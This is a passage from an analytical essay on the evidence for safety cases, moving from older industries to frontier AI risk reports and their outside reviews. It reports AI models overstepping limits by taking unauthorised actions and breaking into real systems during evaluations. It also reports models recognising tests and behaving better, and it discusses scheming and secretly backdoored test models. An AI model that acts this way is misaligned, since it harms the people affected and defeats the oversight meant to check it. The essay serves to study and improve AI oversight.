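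| Confidence that the list of hazards is complete | Calculated confidence that the system is safe |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 85% (original example) | 89.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% |

An analyst who is almost certain that the list is missing a hazard still gets 86% confidence that the system is safe. We can work out what went wrong from the three results, which fit a straight line:

confidence in safety = 86.4% + 3.6% × c

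Here c is the confidence that the list is complete, from 0 to 1. The answer is 90% if the list is certainly complete and 86.4%, which is 96% of 90%, if it is certainly incomplete. The network therefore implies that a system with an unlisted hazard is 96% as likely to be safe as a system without one. If an unlisted hazard instead made the system unsafe half the time, the answer for a certainly incomplete list would be 45%.

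This problem matters because overlooked hazards cause accidents. The assessors at Buncefield had not considered that a vapour cloud could explode. Even if they had been told that their list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete, this method would have lowered their confidence by less than four percentage points.

Another method, by Ayoub and colleagues, can let good evidence mask bad evidence. Graydon and Holloway tested it on an argument about 21 hazards, with mathematical proofs that 20 of them had been eliminated. The method scored the top claim at 0.80 out of 1. When they discredited one proof, cutting its score from 0.80 to 0.05, the top claim's score fell only to 0.77. When they counted 19 of the other hazards as one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, the top claim's score fell to 0.08. The number of hazards on a list depends partly on how the analyst divides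 them, so an analyst could get a better score just by splitting some of them.

A third method bases confidence in a list of hazards on questions about the people who compiled it, such as whether someone else checked the list and whether there is information on the compilers' competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two completely incompetent engineers who work independently and keep excellent records. The method can still produce very high confidence in their work, because information on their competence exists, even though it shows that they are incompetent.

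Supporters of these methods had little evidence that the methods work. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged single steps in an argument on a five-point scale. The typical gap between the method's answer and a student's was 0.7 to 1.1 points, depending on the type of step. This was close to the 0.6 to 1.0 points by which the students' own judgements differed when they judged the same step again. But the researchers used the same experiment to set up the method and to test it, and the students could have been wrong. In a survey about a different method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and the other eight were neutral, after seeing a presentation about it but no data on its accuracy.

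The counterexamples show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail with realistic inputs. A method with odd results in extreme cases might still do better than unaided judgement, so Graydon and Holloway call for more research. They suggest checking whether different people get similar scores for the same argument, whether different but equally good arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last check is hard because accidents are rare. Until somebody does this research, a regulator shouldn't accept a system on the basis of such a score.

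### Planting errors and counting what reviewers find

Researchers can measure reviewers' performance more directly by putting known errors into a safety case and counting how many people find. They would start with a realistic safety case that several experts had already corrected, then plant errors of different kinds. The ammonia vessel could supply some:

| Planted error | Example | How a reviewer could find it |
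|---|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | The valve worked last year, so it will work this year | Read the argument |
| Evidence about the wrong thing | The capacity certificate is for a smaller valve | Open the certificate |
| False number | The boiling rate leaves out cleaning steam | Compare it with the plant's records |
| Unstated assumption | Nothing mentions the isolation valve | Look at the drawings, or ask a fitter |

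Reviewers can find only the first error by reading the argument, so they also need the certificates, records and drawings, and someone to answer questions. Otherwise the experiment would leave out the kind of checking that could have exposed the false assumptions about the Nimrod.

The researchers would then assign reviewers at random to different versions. Half could get the argument as a diagram and half as prose. To test Leveson's claim, half could get an argument that the system is safe, while the rest get the same facts as a neutral list. The researchers could also tell some reviewers that the system has run for 30 years without an accident, or ask them to find reasons to reject it. They should include some safety cases without planted errors, because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every flaw but wouldn't help a regulator.

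The experiment would not need many people. Suppose there are ten planted errors, and reviewers with ordinary instructions find four on average, with a standard deviation of two. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 5.5, each group needs

n = 2 × 7.84 × 2² / 1.5²

or about 28 reviewers. Experienced assessors are busy and expensive, but 56 of them for a day would cost far less than most studies of accidents.

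Greenwell and colleagues planned an experiment much like this. They wanted students and professional engineers to look for fallacious arguments, some with a list of 33 common fallacies and some without. No results appear to have been published. Graydon later proposed timing reviewers as they searched for errors and testing whether formal logic makes an argument harder for managers and engineers to read.

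Software researchers have run a similar experiment on requirements, the documents that specify what a program must do. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* describes how 48 graduate students in teams of three looked for faults with a checklist, with no set method, or with scenarios that assigned each reviewer a particular class of fault. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers. So the design is practical, and the main obstacle to using it for safety cases is probably funding.

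Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because the researchers had to think of them first. Volunteers in a one-day test also don't face a company pressing for approval, and they can't spend months questioning it as a regulator can. The experiment would therefore be better for comparing review methods than for estimating how many flaws a real regulator misses.

### Arguing from doubts

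Several proposed remedies make people look for "defeaters", the specialist term for reasons the argument could be wrong. A defeater can be evidence that a claim is false, or a reason to think the evidence for the claim is too weak or irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby want whoever writes a safety case to search for defeaters systematically, record them in the case and answer each one.

They also suggest asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure of the strength of evidence e for a claim c is

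[P(e if c is true) − P(e if c is false)] / [P(e if c is true) + P(e if c is false)]

The result is near 1 for strong evidence, 0 for useless evidence, and negative for evidence against the claim. The bench test in which the relief valve opened at 20.1 bar might score (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9 as evidence that the valve opens at the right pressure. It scores zero as evidence that ammonia can reach the valve in the plant, because the test would have had the same result with the plant's isolation valve shut. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against using numbers, but the question is useful even when the answers are only "high" or "low".

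Companies can also assign a separate team to write a "countercase", which Bloomfield and Rushby describe as a full argument that the system is not safe. The regulator could then read both arguments. This would address Leveson's worry, since the regulator would no longer see only one side. But a team from the same company might share its colleagues' assumptions or be reluctant to embarrass them.

Searching for doubts can also create false confidence. Diemert and colleagues describe a proposal to measure confidence by the number of defeaters resolved, such as 28 out of 30. That score would be misleading if the two unresolved ones were the serious ones, and a company could raise it by adding trivial doubts and answering them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters found in practice, which could help reviewers know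 what to look for. As with the fallacy list, someone still needs to test whether reviewers who use the taxonomy find more flaws.

### Language models as writers and reviewers

Language models can quickly and cheaply produce doubts about an argument, known as defeaters. Researchers have been testing this ability since at least 2024 (Khakzad Shahandashti, *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*). In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to find defeaters for claims from an engineering project. The two models found many of the same main risks, and each found some that the other missed. Neither found the specific defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, but both identified the general class it belonged to.

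Bloomfield also tried the fish-counting method on the two lists. From about 40 defeaters, the method gave an estimated total of around 70, though Bloomfield warned against taking the figure seriously. Models trained on similar text are likely to miss the same defeaters, which would make the true total higher.

In another test, Bloomfield had Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a simple logical form that software could check. The model kept the meaning of 249 claims (87%) but changed or lost it in the other 36. One claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". Translating the claims back into English exposed many of these errors, but this check can fail. If a model turns a heading about a threat assessment into the claim that the assessment is adequate, the translation back will repeat the mistake.

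*LLMs as Judges* tested four models as reviewers of safety arguments written in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 did best. The models could find and describe some flaws, but they sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to be useful. The study concluded that they could not yet replace human reviewers, though current models would probably do better. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to detecting bias in automated reviews or explaining their results.

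Better models may not solve every problem. Bloomfield worries that their output is persuasive and slightly addictive, and that people will check it less carefully or let it replace their own thinking. This matters even more when a model writes the safety case. Wilkinson thought most of a safety case's benefit came from preparing it, because that is when engineers discover what they don't know. If a model writes a good argument in ten minutes, the engineers may learn nothing about their plant.

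The planted-error experiment would be a good way to test how a model's comments affect reviewers. Researchers could give one group of reviewers the model's comments, give a second group none, and run the model by itself on the same documents. If the comments make people stop looking too soon, the first group would find more of the errors the model flagged, and fewer of those it missed, than the second group.

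## What the evidence implies for frontier AI safety cases

AI developers now publish long documents arguing that the risks from their models are acceptably low. Outside reviewers have examined several of these documents in detail, so we can compare real AI safety cases with those of older industries.

### From proposals to published reports

In 2024, research groups led by Joshua Clymer and Marie Buhl separately proposed safety cases for frontier AI, and both pointed to industries that already used them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, took up the topic the same year. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the institute's researchers have since written templates for arguing either that a model can't carry out a serious cyberattack or that safeguards would contain a model that tried to do harm.

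The institute also tests models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one test in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported the incident in August 2026 but has no legal power to stop a company from releasing a model.

Google DeepMind has made safety cases part of its company policy through its *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, which deals with severe risks from its most capable models. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a model with certain dangerous capabilities needs a safety case, which an internal governance body must approve before general release. In its critique, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk welcomes parts of the update but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

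Anthropic calls its documents "risk reports" because, it explained during a 2025 pilot, it was not claiming to have reached a level of risk fixed in advance. The name resembles the "risk case" that Haddon-Cave proposed after the Nimrod accident. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covered all the company's models, including those used only internally. It rated three of four catastrophic risks as "very low", two of them with the proviso "but not negligible". It rated the fourth, novel chemical and biological weapons, as low with substantial uncertainty.

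### A "very low" risk and a survey of 16 people

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published an itemised review of one of the February ratings. The rating concerns AI that does research and development by itself. Anthropic worries that such AI could speed up a technical field enough to upset the balance of power between countries, or could help AI systems with dangerous goals of their own.

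Written as a safety case, Anthropic's argument looks roughly like this:

- Top claim: the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research is very low.
  - Smaller claim: Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating AI research. Evidence: mainly a survey of 16 Anthropic staff.
  - Smaller claim: AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, such as biology. Evidence: none given.

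Anthropic relied on a survey because its models already did so well on most of its tests that the results could no longer rule much out.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious problems with the survey. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was one in a million, so even 16 identical answers could not establish that the risk was very low.

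Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or had changed their minds. It then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. Following up was sensible, but Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers were worrying. If several of them had misunderstood the question, some of the other 11 may have too.

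The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its title named the risk level that Anthropic wanted to rule in or out, and one table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". This is a plausible example of confirmation bias entering a safety case through its evidence.

METR also found a gap in the reasoning. If AI carried out every experiment while people still chose the research direction, progress might speed up dramatically without full automation. The survey could not have addressed this risk even if all 16 people had answered perfectly.

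METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on evidence from outside the report. Opus 4.6 had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field, and METR had run its own tests on the model. Most of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR said that without it, it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some problems as critical. A regulator that had to accept or refuse the safety case in February could reasonably have refused it, even though the case's conclusion was probably right.

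### What Anthropic corrected in August

Anthropic's next report used a new threshold for AI research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that a model crosses it if Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. The public report put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version had a central estimate just under two but called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

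METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. The difference between 1.97 and 2 hardly matters for safety, but the public wording made a close judgement look certain. Officials' advice on the Ajax armoured vehicle had a similar fault, since it was technically correct but left out much of the known risk.

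The more serious correction concerned the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone make biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the vendors that vetted them could not have screened out a dangerous applicant. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging, so no reviewer saw the conversations the filters would have flagged.

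Anthropic used another model to search the affected conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The February report had listed the filters as a safeguard but had not accounted for the contractor platforms. Like the Nimrod's safety case, which stated that a compartment had fire suppression when it did not, the report relied on a protection that was missing in an important place. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low. It also now believes that other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought. That is a sensible conclusion, and few safety cases in the older industries seem to have publicly stated a similar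 one.

### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published a document closer to a traditional safety case. It argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The argument has two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances.
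2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) reports a review of this case that took six reviewers about four person-months in total. Their best objection is to the first step, where DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from causing severe harm. But in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither failure required stealth, and although both were accidents, checks that miss an accidental fault could also miss a deliberate one.

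The reviewers could not tell exactly what the safety case covered because it left out basic details. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few researchers or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. "The model" might or might not include tools and long-term memory, which could make it more dangerous. The case also did not define severe harm.

They considered the test results moderate evidence that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak evidence that it would lack the same abilities in real use. They also objected that the case relied on tests of the finished model and included little about how the company had developed it or how oversight worked.

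The review may have been harsher than DeepMind deserved. The reviewers looked for reasons to reject the case, and judged it as the basis for a release decision when it may only have been a research exercise. They had little contact with DeepMind, so some of the information they found missing may exist. One of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop the review method they used. But the objections are specific enough for readers to check, and the reviewers also praised DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticise.

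### Can anyone refuse an AI safety case?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment. They must also report serious incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The state can seek fines but does not approve models before release. Anthropic's Risk Reports may meet some legal requirements, but the company addresses California's requirements in separate documents.

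The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Developers that have signed the accompanying code of practice also give the EU's AI Office a report, close to a safety case, on why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They can release the model without the office accepting the report, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand changes, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market.

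So unlike HSE offshore, neither authority can refuse a safety case in advance. The EU can still withdraw a model afterwards, which is a substantial power and could make developers more careful beforehand. That power is less useful if a model can do serious harm in its first weeks, or while only the developer's own staff are using it.

Outside evaluators now have much better access than they had a year ago. In October, Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto what the team publishes. In an earlier review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it did not remove anything (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). In November, OpenAI announced agreements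 with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research.

Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a better reason than avoiding embarrassment. British offshore safety cases are also confidential, but HSE could act on what it read in them, while METR can only publish its findings.

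A board of trustees that helps govern Anthropic can also order an outside review of a risk report. The board did not order one for the August report, but METR reviewed parts of that report anyway.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance for outside audits and put the best current practice at the first. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that review AI companies and so have an interest in more auditing, but the paper still acknowledges how little current audits can establish.

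### The criticism from established safety practice

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but few of the methods behind it.

Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. A developer trains a model, tests it, and then argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing too dangerous. In aerospace, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not only because it didn't crash in tests. They want the case to start before training, with decisions such as whether to remove dangerous biology from the training data, and to continue until the model is retired.

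The offshore record supports this complaint, because HSE had less influence on new platforms when companies submitted their cases late.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the choice of hazards. Clymer's group defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Under this definition, it is unclear whether a model that learns a slightly wrong goal in training is a hazard immediately or only once it could cause harm on that scale. Engineers in other industries would record the hazard early and then estimate how bad it could get.

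Some criticisms are more technical. One AI template goes straight from evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, leaving out the argument that should connect them. This omission matters because the ammonia vessel's safety case failed at the link between evidence and claim.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to the paper, but some of its points already have partial answers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a claim about whether the training processes are likely to have produced dangerous goals, so the company does not rely only on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues also concede that many numerical methods from engineering may not work for AI, and that AI lacks the industry standards from which engineers usually derive detailed safety requirements.

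The best reply is that their standard of comparison is unproven. They assume that AI developers would do better if they followed established practice. But Habli, one of the three, co-wrote the 2021 review that called the evidence for that practice poor. A developer that departs from it may be making a mistake, but nobody has shown that following it prevents accidents. Their example of a better safety case uses evidence from published research and does not assess a particular model, so it can't show that their approach would find more problems.

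This reply also undermines the original proposals, because Clymer's and Buhl's groups used the same industries as a reason to adopt safety cases.

### Five conditions

Even if safety cases had clearly worked offshore, they might not work for AI. Experience in the older industries suggests five conditions that would make success more likely.

| Condition | Older industries | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
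|---|---|---|
| People know the main hazards | Mostly, though Buncefield was an exception | Partly |
| The system stays much the same | Usually for years | No, developers replace models within months |
| There is long operating experience | Decades for ordinary equipment | Enormous use, but little time with each model |
| Evidence predicts behaviour in use | Well for a relief valve, badly for the Nimrod | Doubtful, partly because models can recognise tests |
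| A reviewer has access and can refuse | Yes offshore, no for the Nimrod | Access is improving, but nobody can refuse in advance |

#### Known hazards

Oil companies can learn from earlier fires, but there has been no AI catastrophe of the kind these reports cover. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says its estimates of harm from chemical, biological and nuclear misuse are highly uncertain because historical data is lacking.

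Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model, one acting on goals its developers did not intend, could contribute to disaster. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) objects that ruling out eight chosen scenarios is little evidence about scenarios nobody listed, and that the analysis excludes harm from honest mistakes. The same problem of unlisted scenarios arose at Buncefield. The contractor platforms were an easier hazard to find, though, because someone could have listed every route to the model and checked which had filters. That kind of hazard search should transfer well from engineering.

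#### A stable system

METR published its review of the February report in May, a month after Anthropic had published a risk assessment of a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. By mid-July, Anthropic was also using Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. At this pace, an outside review can be out of date before it is published. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as fast as it was a year earlier.

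Barrett and colleagues point out that DeepMind's safety case depends on its models lacking abilities such as situational awareness, which the company is working to add because they make models more useful. Oil platform owners do not normally work toward changes that would invalidate their own safety cases. Barrett and colleagues therefore want each case to state which observations would invalidate it. Brundage and colleagues similarly want audit findings to expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold.

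#### Operating experience

More people have used AI models than have ever worked on an oil platform, but this experience is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. If Opus 4.6 could fully automate a field of research, somebody would probably have noticed within months, so METR was right to give this evidence weight. A few months without a disaster is weak evidence that a model won't cause rare disasters. A model that would cause one every five years on average has a 95% chance of causing none in the three months before its developer replaces it.

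#### Evidence that predicts behaviour in use

Unlike a relief valve, an AI model can sometimes tell that it is being tested and behave better. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August report. METR's main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report was over how sensitive the company's tests for misalignment were (METR, 2026).

Bloomfield and Rushby's measure of evidence shows how much this could matter. Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time and a dangerous one passes 10% of the time. A pass then scores (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10), or 0.81, as evidence of safety. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and always passes when it does. It passes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 82% of the time, and the score falls to (0.95 − 0.82) / (0.95 + 0.82), or 0.07. The test result looks exactly the same in the safety case but is now almost worthless. (These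 numbers are invented, since nobody knows the true rates.)

Models can also be wrong about whether they are in a test. During the cybersecurity incident that the UK institute reported, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic then edited the record of the incident to make that evidence clearer and ran the model again, and it still took harmful actions. This is worrying, but rerunning an incident with one detail changed is a kind of experiment that accident investigators can rarely do, and could not do after the Nimrod crash.

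#### A reviewer with access and power

This condition probably matters most, because weak review was a factor in the Nimrod accident and in Ajax in 2020. METR's access may now be as good as a regulator's in some respects, but METR still cannot stop a release.

Frontier AI therefore meets none of the five conditions fully. Safety cases can still be useful when the conditions aren't all met, since hospitals met few of them and their teams still found hazards they had not known about. But the best results offshore, such as the changes that followed HSE's questions, depended on a regulator that could refuse to accept a safety case.

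### The case for adopting them anyway

The strongest argument for AI safety cases is that outsiders can check a company's claim only if the company writes it down. METR found the miscounted answer and the 50% problem because Anthropic had stated its conclusion and its evidence. Anthropic could correct its February rating in August because it had given one. If a company published only test scores, outsiders could not check its reasoning.

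Supporters can add that it is unreasonable to wait for proof that safety cases prevent accidents. Major accidents are too rare to settle the question quickly, and the first clear evidence might be a catastrophe. Writing a case and paying for a review of it, at four person-months in Barrett's example, costs little compared with training a frontier model. Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. A 2024 law that required particular tests might now require tests that no longer distinguish between models, whereas a goal-setting law would make the company find better evidence.

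A critic could fairly reply that most of these benefits come from disclosure and outside review, which a government could require without asking for an argument that the model is safe. But the gap in Anthropic's reasoning about partial automation was visible only because there was an argument to read, so the argument does seem to add something beyond disclosure and review.

Leveson's objection to goal-setting rules is harder to answer. Regulators can tell a company to show that a model won't scheme, but if nobody has a reliable way to show it, the company will submit whatever evidence it has. The 16-person survey could be an example of this.

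### The case against

The strongest argument against AI safety cases is that they could help a company release a dangerous model. Managers under commercial pressure would have a long, carefully argued document that describes the risk as "very low". The company chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and makes the decision, as the Ministry of Defence did with the Nimrod. It can also change the test, as Anthropic did when it redefined two of its risk thresholds between February and August. thezvi expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, any frontier developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it.

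Feakins and colleagues summarise a related criticism from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks safety cases make people reason worse, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. Skilled safety researchers are scarce, so time they spend defending a conclusion could displace more useful work.

Supporters can point out that Anthropic's reports have not been especially comforting. The company raised its misalignment rating from very low to low in August even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". It also disclosed embarrassing failures that outsiders might never have found. thezvi was sceptical of the reports at first but now thinks they contain a lot that the company did not have to publish. It's less clear whether the reports have changed what the company releases. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, but it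 could have several reasons for this, such as having built the model for internal work.

These voluntary reports may also be a poor guide to compulsory ones. Candor is riskier for a company when a regulator could use its words to block a product, and the hospital teams faced the same problem. If regulators gain that power, reviewers will need access to the private evidence, because the public reports are likely to become more guarded.

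Much of the disagreement depends on what companies would do without a safety case. If they would release the model anyway, writing one takes some time and may expose a problem. If they would otherwise delay the release, a persuasive but weak case could do serious harm. A government could reduce that danger by treating a safety case as something to challenge, and never as enough by itself to justify a release.

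### Studies that AI makes possible

Researchers could learn more about safety cases from AI than from oil platforms, because they can copy a model, run it millions of times and change one thing at a time.

The cheapest study would plant flaws in real AI safety cases and count how many reviewers find. Anthropic's reports and DeepMind's case would be good starting material. Some reviewers would see only the public version, while others would also get the private evidence and could question staff. Comparing the two groups would give a direct estimate of how much the extra access helps reviewers find flaws. If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second found a given flaw, the study would need about 40 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some of the planted flaws should be missing safeguards, like the filters on the contractor platforms, because those are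 hard to spot from the text alone.

Researchers could go further and plant flaws in the models themselves, by secretly training some to misbehave in rare situations and leaving others alone. Each team would get one model without knowing which kind it was, and decide whether to approve it. Half the teams would write a safety case first, and the other half would spend the same time testing however they liked. Comparing their decisions would show whether writing a safety case leads to better ones, which planting errors in a document cannot show. Anthropic already trains deliberately flawed models to study its own methods. The main doubt is whether artificial flaws resemble those that arise naturally.

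Keeping a public log of changes would not require an experiment. For each objection, the company and the reviewer would record whether it led to a clearer document, a new test, a new safeguard or a delayed release. HSE did something similar for a sample of offshore cases. METR has made a start by publishing reviews of reports before and after expected changes, as it did for Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also includes a public list of corrections.

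In its review of the February report on automated research, METR raised nine issues, then dropped two of them in its updated version because it expected Anthropic to revise the report. Both changes were to the document rather than to the model or its safeguards. One review is far too small a sample to generalize from, and this one came after the model's release, when there was less left to change. With a few dozen logs, researchers could compare reviews before and after release, and see whether reviewers with more access prompt changes to models or safeguards as well as to reports.

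If developers adopt safety cases at different times, researchers could also count incidents before and after each adoption. The developers that have not started yet would show how incident rates were changing without safety cases, as in Bennear's study of American factories. There are only a few frontier developers, so a better version would compare many separate uses of AI within one company. Anthropic or OpenAI could list the internal tasks it gives to AI agents, choose at random which get a safety case first, and count unauthorised actions in each group.

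Such events may be common enough. thezvi describes 141,006 runs in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access during evaluations. In three of them the models broke into real systems, a rate of about one break-in per 47,000 runs. To detect a halving of that rate, each group would need 47 expected break-ins, as in the oil platform calculation, or about 2.2 million runs. A large developer could plausibly reach that number. In practice it would need more, because runs in the same faulty test environment tend to fail together and the models in those tests lacked their usual safeguards.

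The count would have to use the same automated search of the logs in both groups. Public databases would be a poor substitute. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, records Anthropic's own risk report. If researchers counted such entries, a company that started publishing honest safety cases would appear to become more dangerous. Anthropic discovered its three break-ins only when it searched its old records after similar events at OpenAI, so a company that never searches would appear to have none.
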